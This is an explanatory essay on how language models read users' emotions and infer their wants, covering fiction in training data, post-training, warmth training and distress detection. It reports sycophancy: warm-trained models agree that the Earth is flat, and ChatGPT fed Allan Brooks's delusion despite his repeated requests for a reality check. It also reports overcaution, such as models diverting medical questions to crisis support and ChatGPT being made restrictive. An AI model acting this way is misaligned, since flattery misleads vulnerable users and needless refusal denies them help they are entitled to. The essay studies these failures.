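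A request to fix a table leaves little doubt about whether the user is writing fiction. A long account of a breakup leaves more, particularly if the user quotes what each person said and builds up to the moment one of them left. Such an account looks a lot like first-person fiction. It is also unclear when someone who has been writing a story with an assistant starts talking about their own day.

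There is some evidence that personal conversations change how models behave. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instructed three open models to play 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost. They compared the models' average internal activity in these roles with the activity when the models answered as themselves, and used the difference to measure how close a model is to its usual assistant character.

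Coding and how-to questions kept the models close to that character, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. When the researchers artificially pushed a model's activity far from the assistant end of the scale, the model often began to write in a mystical, theatrical style.

The late worker's request is therefore the kind that keeps a model in its ordinary role, while someone describing a divorce may draw it toward a more dramatic one. However, the scale measures which character the model is playing. A model could drift toward a theatrical style and still judge the user's feelings correctly.

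The base rate also matters less in personal conversations. When someone describes a divorce at length, their words are usually much better evidence of how they feel than assumptions about people in general. The base rate has the most influence on short, ambiguous messages, which often come in settings that are easy to recognize. The danger is greatest when such a message comes in a personal conversation, as when a user spends an hour describing a breakup and then writes, "Anyway, I'm fine." Even then, it may be right to assume a high base rate of distress, because many people in that position are upset.

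Researchers could test the objection without training a new model. They could put the same short message in a work chat, a long personal chat and a short story, and ask a model how likely the writer is to be upset. If its estimates for the two chats matched what real writers reported, it would be using the right base rates.

### What models pick up from novels

The clearest evidence that patterns in fiction can change a model's answers concerns social bias, not the reading of emotion. For *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules” for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) collected 593 popular novels published between 1950 and 2019. For each decade, they took new copies of Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral 8x7B and fine-tuned them, meaning they trained them further, on that decade's novels.

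Each copy then completed sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is..." 50 times, and GPT-4 sorted the answers. The Llama copy trained on 1950s novels made the CEO a woman 8 percent of the time and a man 60 percent. The copy trained on 2010s novels made the CEO a woman 22 percent of the time and a man 42 percent. When the sentence was about someone defacing a monument, 22 percent of the 1950s copy's answers associated the act with Islam, compared with 48 percent of the 2010s copy's answers.

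Some of these figures depend on very few answers, since 8 percent of 50 is four and 22 percent is eleven. The trend was also unsteady, since the share of female CEOs was only 4 percent for both the 1960s and the 1980s.

Madhusudan and colleagues could not apply an older method, which counts the words that occur near each other, to "CEO" in the 1950s novels because the word did not occur there. The 1950s copy therefore cannot have learned about CEOs from mentions of them in the novels. It may have generalized from how the novels portray men and women in other roles, or relied on its earlier training. If it generalized, a model could also take a broad lesson about feelings from novels and apply it to people no novel describes.

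The three models gave similar answers after training on the same books. On average across the decades, they made a nurse a woman 69 to 73 percent of the time. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from the books rather than from the models' earlier training. But the models had already learned from similar web text, so they may all have associated nurses with women from the start.

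The experiment also does not show that a model carries a pattern from one register into another. Many of the test sentences could have come from a novel, including "I had been searching for the murderer for three days now." If a model completes that sentence as a novelist would, it has recognized the register correctly. Because no copy of the model was trained on nonfiction from the same decades, the results could reflect the attitudes of each period more than anything particular to fiction.

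Fine-tuning only on novels is also a much stronger treatment than an assistant normally gets. In ordinary pretraining, novels are mixed with far more text of other kinds, and post-training follows.

### What post-training does to drama

If fiction leads models to expect drama, the effect should be easiest to see after pretraining and before post-training. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of OLMo 32B, an open model, from before post-training and from three points during it. Each version received the beginning of a short story and wrote a continuation. A classifier labeled the main emotion in each sentence, and the researchers compared the results with the author's own ending. The table gives approximate results for stories from *The New Yorker*.

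| Main emotion in the sentence | Human authors | Model after pretraining | Model after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The pretrained model wrote more than twice as much conflict as the human authors. Li, Zhu and colleagues suggest that web text contains too much writing from emotionally charged genres. This is roughly what the claim about fiction predicts, at least for how a model writes.

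After post-training, the same model wrote much less conflict than the human authors and much more neutral narration. Its errors had changed direction, from too much drama to too little. It was closer to the human authors than before on conflict and surprise, and about as far from them as before on neutral sentences. These figures do not support Li, Zhu and colleagues' claim that the model ended up further from the human authors.

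Three other model families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, changed in the same direction. Conflict and surprise together made up 55 to 68 percent of sentences in the pretrained versions and 33 to 39 percent in the post-trained versions, which is a little below the human authors' 41 percent.

The instructions may explain part of the change. The pretrained model just continued the text, while the later versions were asked to continue the story. The study also concerns writing, and a model that writes calm stories could still see drama in a user's messages.

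Sadness and warmth stayed fairly stable during the later stages of post-training, while conflict fell sharply. If a model's reading of emotion followed the same pattern, it would underestimate anger more than sadness, so it might take an irritated reply for a hurt one. Lv and colleagues found this mistake when models read "grievance" into a junior employee's restrained resistance. Either novels or post-training could produce it.

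Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar shift in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Post-training made the patterns for "playful," "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" less active, and those for "reflective," "brooding" and "gloomy" more active. The changes were much the same for neutral and emotionally charged questions, with a correlation of 0.90. The researchers measured this activity just before the assistant's reply, so it probably reflects the tone of that reply more than how the model represents the user.

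### Emotions that are too tidy

A model might also misread people because it treats each emotion as more uniform than it is. One person may feel guilty about something they did on purpose, and another about an accident they could not have prevented. A model that treats all guilt alike will read one of them more accurately than the other.

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) tests for this with 270 everyday situations covering 15 emotions. The researchers asked 72 people in the United States and eight models to imagine being in a situation and feeling a named emotion, then to rate the situation on 17 appraisals, such as how pleasant it was and how much effort it required. Each person rated 30 situations.

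The ratings place each situation at a point in a space with 17 dimensions, and the situations for one emotion form a cloud of points. The researchers measured how far apart the clouds were and how much each one varied internally:

separation ratio = average distance between different emotions ÷ average distance between two random halves of the same emotion

All eight models had a higher ratio than people did, and their clouds were both further apart and more compact. A simple program that tried to identify the emotion from the ratings had an average F1 score of 0.63 to 0.80 with the models' ratings, but 0.26 with people's. Disagreement among the human raters could explain some of this gap, though the researchers report that their results hold when they control for noise in the human data.

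When the models judged someone else's situation instead of their own, a task closer to what an assistant does, their categories became even tidier. They also rated the same unpleasant situations as less unpleasant when they happened to someone else, which a model that had learned to expect melodrama should not do.

To find out when this tidiness arises, the researchers examined versions of OLMo 3 7B from different stages of training. After pretraining, each emotion already had too little variety, but the boundaries between emotions were less sharp than people's. The boundaries sharpened most after midtraining, an intermediate stage that used text with a lot of reasoning. Post-training made little further difference.

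Fiction may have contributed to the lack of variety, since its conventions reduce the many ways of feeling an emotion to a few recognizable ones. Other pretraining data could have too, including textbooks that give one typical example of each emotion. Fiction is a poor explanation for the sharp boundaries, because they appeared while the model was training on reasoning-heavy text. These results come from one small model, and larger ones may develop differently.

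### Comparing the explanations

Two more explanations don't involve fiction. Models may have picked up the language of counseling and self-help, which often describes people as "overwhelmed" or "anxious" and in need of support. They may also have learned what an average observer would conclude from a message, and so make the same mistakes that human readers tend to make.

Each explanation predicts a somewhat different kind of error.

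| Explanation | Errors it predicts | Fit with recorded errors |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic fiction | Feelings stronger than people report, and hidden hurt behind plain remarks | Mixed. Models read resistance as hurt, but also chose "angry" where writers had put "furious" |
| Post-training that favors calm | Milder feelings than people report, especially milder anger | Good for the milder words, but poor for the exaggerated surprise GPT-4 saw in story characters |
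| Counseling and self-help language | Stress or vulnerability in place of other feelings | Good for "overwhelmed" and "anxious," and for resistance read as hurt |
| The average observer's view | The same mistakes that human readers make | Good. GPT-4 was usually closer to the average reader than to the author |
| Over-tidy categories | A typical version of each emotion, with unusual cases missed | Plausible for the repeated use of a few words, but hardly tested on real users |

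The milder words that Shu and colleagues found fit poorly with the claim about dramatic fiction, and "overwhelmed" sounds more like a word from an advice column than from a romance.

Understated fiction could teach models to prefer mild words. But if dramatic novels can explain words that are too strong and restrained novels can explain words that are too mild, any error would count as evidence that fiction is the cause. The claim is testable only if its defenders specify in advance which novels a model learned from and whether those novels should make its word choices stronger or milder.

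The milder words may result from how the models choose answers rather than from a bias. Suppose in a hundred similar posts, 60 writers used "angry" and 40 used "furious." A model that always gives the more likely word will answer "angry" every time, and all 40 of its errors will be too mild. Shu and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answers, so this could explain part of the result. It explains "overwhelmed" less well, because writers preferred plainer words such as "sad" and "tired."

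The posts themselves are also a problem. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026), which uses the same collection, points out that the hidden word may describe only one part of a post rather than its overall emotion. If a person felt happy about one detail of a miserable week, a model that answered for the whole week would get no credit. The researchers therefore kept only texts of up to 50 words with a single emotion label, and used GPT-4o to remove those whose label did not fit the whole text. Shu and colleagues used posts that were much longer on average, so some of the errors they recorded may have this cause.

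Shu and colleagues' results also include a small test of the counseling explanation. Two of their models were versions of RoBERTa and Longformer that other researchers had trained further on text about mental health. The extra training did not help them find the writer's word. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 31.8 to 31.3 percent, and Longformer's from 30.9 to 27.7 percent. More text about feelings does not necessarily make a model better at recognizing them. But the accuracy figures do not show whether the extra text made the models predict "overwhelmed" more often.

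None of the recorded errors is evidence for fiction alone. Reading resistance as hurt comes closest, but dramatic fiction, counseling language, and post-training that dampens anger more than sadness could each explain it. Several causes could also act together. For example, a model might learn from novels that short replies hide feelings, and from advice columns that the hidden feeling is usually stress. Listing more errors is unlikely to separate these causes. Researchers would have to vary the amount of fiction in the training data and see which errors change.

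### A direct test

Such an experiment would start with two models that differ only in their pretraining data. One would train on a normal mixture that includes novels, scripts and fan fiction. For the other, researchers would replace the fiction with the same amount of recorded conversation and first-person web writing. Roland and So replaced it with more Wikipedia text, so their comparison could not show what fiction adds beyond other writing about feelings.

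Both copies would then go through the same post-training. People should write the example replies, because replies written by another model could reintroduce habits that model learned from fiction. Researchers would test each copy before and after this stage.

Every model would read two sets of messages. One would come from real users working on ordinary tasks, who rate how upset they are from 0 to 10 right after sending a message. This set should include many people who just want a table fixed and feel nothing in particular. The other would come from new, unpublished stories whose writers have recorded how upset each character is. The models would rate each message on the same scale, and a model's error would be the average distance between its rating and the recorded one.

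The fiction effect is then a difference between two differences:

fiction effect = (error on users with fiction − error on users without it) − (error on characters with fiction − error on characters without it)

Subtracting the result for characters corrects for any change in the model's general ability. If the novels were just worse training text, errors would rise for users and characters alike, and the effect would be zero. But the effect alone is not enough to support the claim, as these invented results show.

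| What fiction does | Change in error on users | Change in error on characters | Fiction effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its conventions carry over to users | +0.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| The model learns them but keeps them for fiction | 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| It makes the model worse at reading anyone | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |
| It makes the model better at reading anyone | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

The claim that fiction causes the errors requires a positive effect and a rise in the error on users. The fiction-trained model should also rate contented users as more upset than they are. If it overestimated upset before post-training but not afterward, post-training would have removed the problem. If both copies began to overestimate upset only after post-training, fiction would not be the cause.

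No filter could find all the fiction on the web, so the filtered copy would still be trained on some, though much less. Two copies of a model can also differ by chance, so researchers would need to train several pairs. They could also vary the kind of fiction, since romance and understated literary stories might have opposite effects.

The experiment would also need many messages from people who are not upset. Suppose fiction raised the share of these people that a model misjudged as upset from 10 to 15 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 700 of their messages per model, or fewer if both models read the same messages. AttuneBench, which has some of the best data on users' feelings during chats, contains 200 conversations with only 11 people.

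## From what users feel to what they want

An assistant that reads a user's feelings correctly can still give the wrong reply. Two people may be equally upset about losing a job, but one wants sympathy and the other wants a better résumé by Friday. A third may mention the job loss only to explain why the résumé is out of date, and would rather the assistant not discuss it.

Preference inference means working out what a user wants beyond the literal request. It is a separate task from inferring emotion, but the fifth premise is that misreading users' emotions changes what assistants take them to want. Evidence supports this premise only if it shows that a misreading changes the reply and makes it suit the user less well.

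### How stories could fill the gap

An assistant that knows someone is upset still needs an expectation about what upset people want in order to decide how to respond. Fiction offers several such expectations, since its characters receive consolation when they are in distress, confront each other when they are in conflict, and reconcile after a confession.

Suppose a user complains that her sister has again left her to organize their father's birthday, then asks for a short message about who is bringing the cake. In a novel, the cake would probably start an argument about things the sisters have resented for years. An assistant that followed this pattern might draft a message telling the sister how hurtful she has been. But the user may have decided long ago to avoid that argument, and her anger doesn't show that she has changed her mind.

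Suppose a man admits that he lied to his boss about a deadline and asks how to finish the work by Monday. The assistant may help him apologize instead of helping him plan the work. It could be right that he feels guilty and still misjudge what he wants.

These expectations could also come from advice columns and self-help books, which often recommend talking things through. Researchers could separate the two kinds of error by asking users, right after they send a message, how they feel and what kind of reply they want. If a model identified the feelings correctly but kept consoling people who wanted a fix, its error would be about what users want.

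### When a misreading changes the reply

Suppose an assistant can either simply answer a request or add comfort that the user did not ask for. Comfort is worth +4 points if the user is upset and −2 if not, compared with 0 for simply answering. If *p* is the chance that the user is upset:

value of comfort = 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 2

Given the base rate for a work chat, the late worker's "I'm fine" left a 25 percent chance that she was upset. Given the base rate for a dramatic scene, it left a 75 percent chance. At 25 percent, comfort is worth −0.5, so the assistant should just fix the table. At 75 percent, comfort is worth +2.5, so an assistant that wrongly used the base rate for a dramatic scene would offer it.

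If a thousand people sent this message and 250 of them were upset, comforting everyone would gain 1,000 points from those 250 and lose 1,500 from the other 750.

The reply changes only when the estimate crosses one in three, where comfort is worth exactly 0. A model that put the chance at 5 percent instead of 25 would badly misjudge the late worker's feelings but would still fix the table without comment. Many misreadings are probably harmless because they don't change the reply.

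The calculation also assumes that everyone who is upset wants comfort. Suppose only 40 percent of them do, and the rest find it as unwelcome as people who are not upset do. If 75 percent of users are upset, only 30 percent of users want comfort, and the value of offering it falls to −0.2. An assistant that consoled all these users could do more harm than good, even if it was right about how they felt.

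The assistant could instead ask, "Is everything all right, or shall I just fix the table?" Suppose we subtract 0.75 points per user for the time and irritation of being asked, and users always answer truthfully. The assistant would then comfort only the people who are upset, so asking is worth 4*p* − 0.75.

| Reply | Value at a 25% chance of upset | Value at a 75% chance of upset |
|---|---|---|
| Simply answer | 0 | 0 |
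| Add comfort | −0.5 | +2.5 |
| Ask first | +0.25 | +2.25 |

Asking is the best choice at 25 percent, but comforting the user is slightly better at 75 percent. A model that assumes a base rate of 75 percent when the true rate is 25 percent would therefore skip the question that could have corrected it. If asking lowered the score by more than 1 point, the best choice at 25 percent would be to answer without asking.

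A question also helps only if the assistant accepts the reply. If the late worker answers "No, really, I'm fine" and the assistant treats this as further evidence of hurt, as a reader of novels might, the question has only wasted her time.

### How well models infer goals

An early test, *Reading Users' Minds from What They Say* (Zhu, Chong and colleagues, 2024), compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 20 human designers, whose work includes figuring out what customers need. Twenty-four people commented on products they had bought or intended to buy, described their goals, and rated how far those goals reflected each of 13 psychological needs, such as autonomy, security and competence. The models and designers then read the comments and tried to infer the goals and ratings.

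Zhu and colleagues distinguished three kinds of goal. For someone with a portable charger, the task might be to charge a phone while traveling, the steps might include charging the battery before the trip, and the wider aim might be to feel safe because help is always within reach.

To compare two descriptions of a goal, the researchers used a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers representing its meaning. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists:

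cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

Here *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position, and the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1.

In the charger example, a designer scored 0.79 on the task and 0.57 on the wider aims, while GPT-4 scored 0.80 and 0.59. The user had written about staying connected and feeling safe. GPT-4 correctly suggested being connected, but added being organized and efficient, which the user had not mentioned.

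Across all the comments, GPT-4 matched the designers and did better on some of the goal tasks. GPT-3.5 was good at inferring goals but had trouble with psychological needs. Longer comments did not make inferences more accurate, for either people or models. Prompting the models to reason in several steps did not help overall either.

This is modest evidence that models in 2024 could infer goals as well as people could. Most participants were students or staff at one university, and nearly half of the designers had little or no experience of user research. Staying on topic also raises the similarity scores, so a guess that a charger's owner wants to charge things will score fairly well. The users were describing products, not asking anyone for help, so the study did not test whether a model could tell a request for sympathy from a request for a solution.

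AttuneBench came closer, since models had to predict which of two replies a person had preferred, and even the best model often chose wrongly.

Common Sense Media, which assesses technology for families, found a similar weakness when it tested how Claude responds to teenagers on sensitive topics. It concluded that a general-purpose assistant cannot reliably judge when to give information, when to listen and when to refer someone to outside help. Any of these could be the right response to the same feeling.

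### Warmth and false beliefs

Training an assistant to be warm with everyone means guessing what users want before they write anything. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what else such training changes. They had GPT-4o rewrite the assistant's replies in 1,617 user-shared ChatGPT conversations more warmly, telling it to keep the facts the same. They then trained five models on the results, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama.

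The researchers gave the original and warm models questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. They added a statement of feeling, a false belief or both to some questions. In one example, the user felt down about everything and thought the Earth was flat. The original model replied that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm model sympathized and agreed that it was flat.

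The table shows how many percentage points higher the warm models' error rate was than the originals'.

| What the message contained | Increase in errors |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and any of three emotions | 8.9 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and deference to the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

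The last two figures come from a separate analysis, in which the increase for questions alone was 6.8 points. Anger and happiness did not significantly change the effect of warmth training, so much of the result for emotions comes from sadness.

In making these errors, the warm models seem to have treated agreement as part of comforting someone. The errors do not show that the models misread sadness, since the users in the test stated it outright. A sad person who asks whether the Earth is flat may well want kindness, but presumably also wants a correct answer.

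Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn this from human conversations in which people soften the truth to be kind, or from raters who reward warmth over correctness. Neither explanation involves fiction. Three models trained on the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten in a cold style, did about as well as the original models or better, so training on these conversations did not in itself make the models worse.

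Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the conclusion. They trained three smaller models on 15,870 shared conversations, with the replies in their original tone, a warm tone, or a tone matched to the subject. On several tests, training on the original replies did at least as much damage as training on the warm ones. Llama's score on a set of math problems fell by 14 points with the original replies but rose by 2 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the damage to the mismatch between long chats and short factual questions.

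Both results could be right, because smaller models may lose abilities more easily in any further training. Shi and colleagues trained models with about 8 billion parameters, while the models in the cold-style test had at least 32 billion.

A second experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that tone still matters. They collected 4,803 examples on subjects closer to the tests and wrote two sets of replies to the same prompts. One set was always warm. The other was direct for math, professional for medicine, firm where a user might be seeking agreement, and warm for emotional support. The table shows the models' results on an honesty test, which checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

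| Model | Before training | Always warm | Tone matched to subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 68% | 55% | 62% |

All three models were more honest with matched tones than with constant warmth. But matching reduced flattery only slightly. Llama avoided siding with the user in only 9.6 percent of the test cases, up from 3.7 percent. Its score on a programming test fell by 11 points.

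Each reply's tone depended on the collection the example came from, not on the particular message. Real requests often combine practical and emotional needs. Shi and colleagues describe a student who has spent hours on a math problem and feels stupid because everyone said it was easy. That student needs both the solution and a kind word, and a rule that every math question gets a direct answer would leave out the kind word.

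### Detecting distress

Developers have worked hardest on cases where failing to notice a user's feelings could be dangerous. OpenAI says it has taught ChatGPT to recognize distress better and now sends sensitive conversations to safer models. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), an October 2025 update made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts led to 65 to 80 percent fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards.

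The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of replies that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27 to 92 percent for prompts related to psychosis, and from 77 to 91 percent for prompts related to suicide. These figures do not measure how often the model was right about what a person felt.

Emergencies are rare among users. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 percent of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Another 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

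With rates this low, even a good system will raise many false alarms, but accepting them may be the right policy. Suppose that mentioning a helpline is worth +200 points to someone in danger and −1 to anyone else. The assistant should then mention it whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 201, or about 0.5 percent. If 0.15 percent of users are in danger, and they are ten times as likely as other users to send a particular message, then someone who sends it has about a 1.5 percent chance of being in danger. That is above the threshold, so the assistant should mention the helpline, even though more than 98 percent of the people who see it will not need it.

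A false alarm does less harm if the user still gets what they asked for. In another test, Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate statements to ordinary questions. With these additions, the untrained version of Llama 3.1 8B got 29 percent of medical reasoning questions right, down from 43 percent, and sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering. Someone who is frightened about a symptom usually wants to know what it means, and the answer could include a helpline number. However, the researchers wrote the emotional statements themselves, and the model is small and old.

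Anthropic acknowledges that users' intentions are often ambiguous, and tests Claude on clearly worrying, harmless and unclear messages. According to Toolnavs, three Claude models from 2025 responded appropriately to between 98.6 and 99.3 percent of single messages with a clear risk. Anthropic also found that the models refused at most 0.075 percent of harmless requests. But refusal rates don't capture every false alarm, since a model can answer a harmless question and still treat the person as fragile.

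Developers can also become too cautious. *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns. Altman conceded that this made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without mental health problems.

Assistants sometimes deliberately withhold what a user wants. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Mental Health Safeguards for ChatGPT*, OpenAI decided that ChatGPT should not directly answer questions such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" and should help users think the decision through instead. A user who wanted a yes or no might feel misunderstood, but the reply would come from OpenAI's policy, not from misreading the user's feelings.

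### Stock plots in long conversations

The journal article *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* connects this kind of failure more directly with storytelling. It describes a pattern called affirmative narration, in which a chatbot keeps a user engaged by affirming them through a story. The chatbot comes across as an intelligent and reliable character, and the conversation takes on a familiar plot, both of which affirm users and isolate them. The examples include people who became delusional or killed themselves after long conversations with a chatbot. Such cases can show how the pattern works, but not how common it is or whether novels in the training data produced it.

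DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times article, describes the case of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Canada who asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over the next three weeks, he spent 300 hours talking to it and came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting global payments. ChatGPT told him to warn the authorities, and later said that a national security agency was probably watching him.

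Jared Moore, a computer science researcher at Stanford, read parts of the transcript and speculated that chatbots may have learned to hold people's attention by following the narrative arcs of thrillers, science fiction and film scripts in their training data. Nobody tested this idea by changing a model's training data. According to the article, OpenAI might have trained ChatGPT to maximize engagement, which could also produce such cliffhangers. OpenAI's safety research lead replied that the company wants users to come back but not to stay for hours.

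Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, gives an explanation that relies less on the training data. She calls chatbots "improv machines" because they build on what has happened in a conversation, as improvising actors build on a scene. Once the chat had become a story about a world-changing discovery, advising the user to get some sleep would have disrupted the story.

A small test by the reporters fits Toner's explanation. When they gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash parts of the conversation to continue, both responded much as ChatGPT had. But when Brooks described his theory to Gemini in a new chat, it put the chance that the theory was true at close to zero. Gemini could evidently recognize the delusion when no story was under way. Fiction may have taught these models how thrillers continue, but whether they continued one seems to have depended on the conversation so far.

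Brooks had also told ChatGPT what he wanted. He asked for a reality check more than fifty times, and each time it reassured him. It recognized his distress only after the delusion had collapsed and he told it how badly the experience had affected his mental health. The Times read only one user's conversations this closely, so the case does not show how often assistants override such requests. OpenAI has since announced tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, which single-message tests cannot replace.

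### Users who want fiction

Many people want a chatbot to follow a plot. NYU Tandon's *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions* describes research on Character.AI, a service where users create characters and talk to them. In a sample of nearly 1,500 popular chatbots, about 63 percent were designed for romantic or intimate conversation, and about 39 percent were based on films, games, anime or other fiction. A chatbot could belong to both groups.

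The romantic characters were often celebrities, chief executives or mafia bosses, and some were jealous or possessive. Julia Kieserman, who led the research with Rosanna Bellini, said the chatbots seemed closer to fan fiction than to a replacement for companionship.

For these users, the conventions of fiction are the right guide. If a user playing a wounded knight writes "I'm fine," a companion character who takes this literally and changes the subject has missed the point of the scene. A model trained on no romances would probably be worse at role-playing them.

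A model still has to infer what each user prefers. Some users complained that characters became sexual too quickly and spoiled a story they had carefully built up. Others objected to restrictions on romantic or explicit scenes. A model that knows the genre can tell what might happen next, but not how quickly a particular user wants the story to get there.

The assistant also has to notice when the user stops playing. The user playing the knight may write "I'm fine, let's leave it there" because it is late, and a model that stayed in the story would attribute the words to the knight rather than to the tired user. Safety systems can make the opposite mistake and treat fiction as real. According to Toolnavs, the crisis banner in Claude's app can also appear in response to fictional scenarios. This may puzzle a novelist but does little harm if the conversation can continue.

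The figures describe popular characters on one service, not chatbot use in general. They also do not show how often users switched between playing a character and speaking for themselves, which is when confusion seems most likely.

### What could help

Asking is useful mainly when an assistant is unsure. With the values in the decision example, asking is worth −0.55 if only 5 percent of users are upset, so an assistant that checked on everyone who wanted a table fixed would do more harm than good. An assistant can reduce the harm by asking about the task instead of the user's mood. If it asks "Shall I fix only this column, or check the others too?", it assumes nothing about how the user feels, and someone who is upset can still say so.

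An assistant could also state what it thinks the user wants and let the user correct it. *OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested a chat interface that tracks a user's requests and suggestions, shows whether the replies are meeting them and explains its judgments. Participants who used it spent less time and effort reaching their goals, and tried new ways to overcome misunderstandings. This is encouraging evidence for stating goals openly, but it may not apply to feelings, because a wrong guess like "You seem hurt" is intrusive in a way that "You want the columns aligned" is not.

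Users often correct an assistant without being asked. When the user working late answered sympathy with "just fix the table," she made clear what she wanted. An assistant that treated what she felt and what she wanted as separate questions could fix the table without deciding whether her "fine" was sincere, and it could leave out the sympathy the next time she asked for help with a document.

An assistant should not generalize too much from the woman's correction, because she might want sympathy on another evening. Memory across conversations could help it apply the correction, but could also preserve a wrong idea about her. Toner suspects that ChatGPT's memory feature makes delusional conversations worse, because a new chat no longer starts afresh.

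Developers also need to distinguish corrections from approval. Toner points out that users tend to like models that tell them they are great, so a system trained on what pleases people can learn to flatter them. A correction such as "That's not what I asked for" is better evidence of what a user wants than a high rating for a flattering reply.

Training on self-reported feelings would address a different problem, models' reliance on observers' labels. Even a few examples can help, as they did when GPT-4o had to guess hidden emotion words in Reddit posts. To correct a base rate of emotion learned from drama, the reports would have to come from ordinary conversations and include the many people who felt nothing in particular.

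Even if users reported their feelings, the assistant would still have to guess what they wanted. Developers could add a second question, such as whether the person had hoped for comfort, a solution or no comment at all. With enough answers, they could estimate what share of upset people want comfort in each setting, a figure that had to be invented for the decision example.
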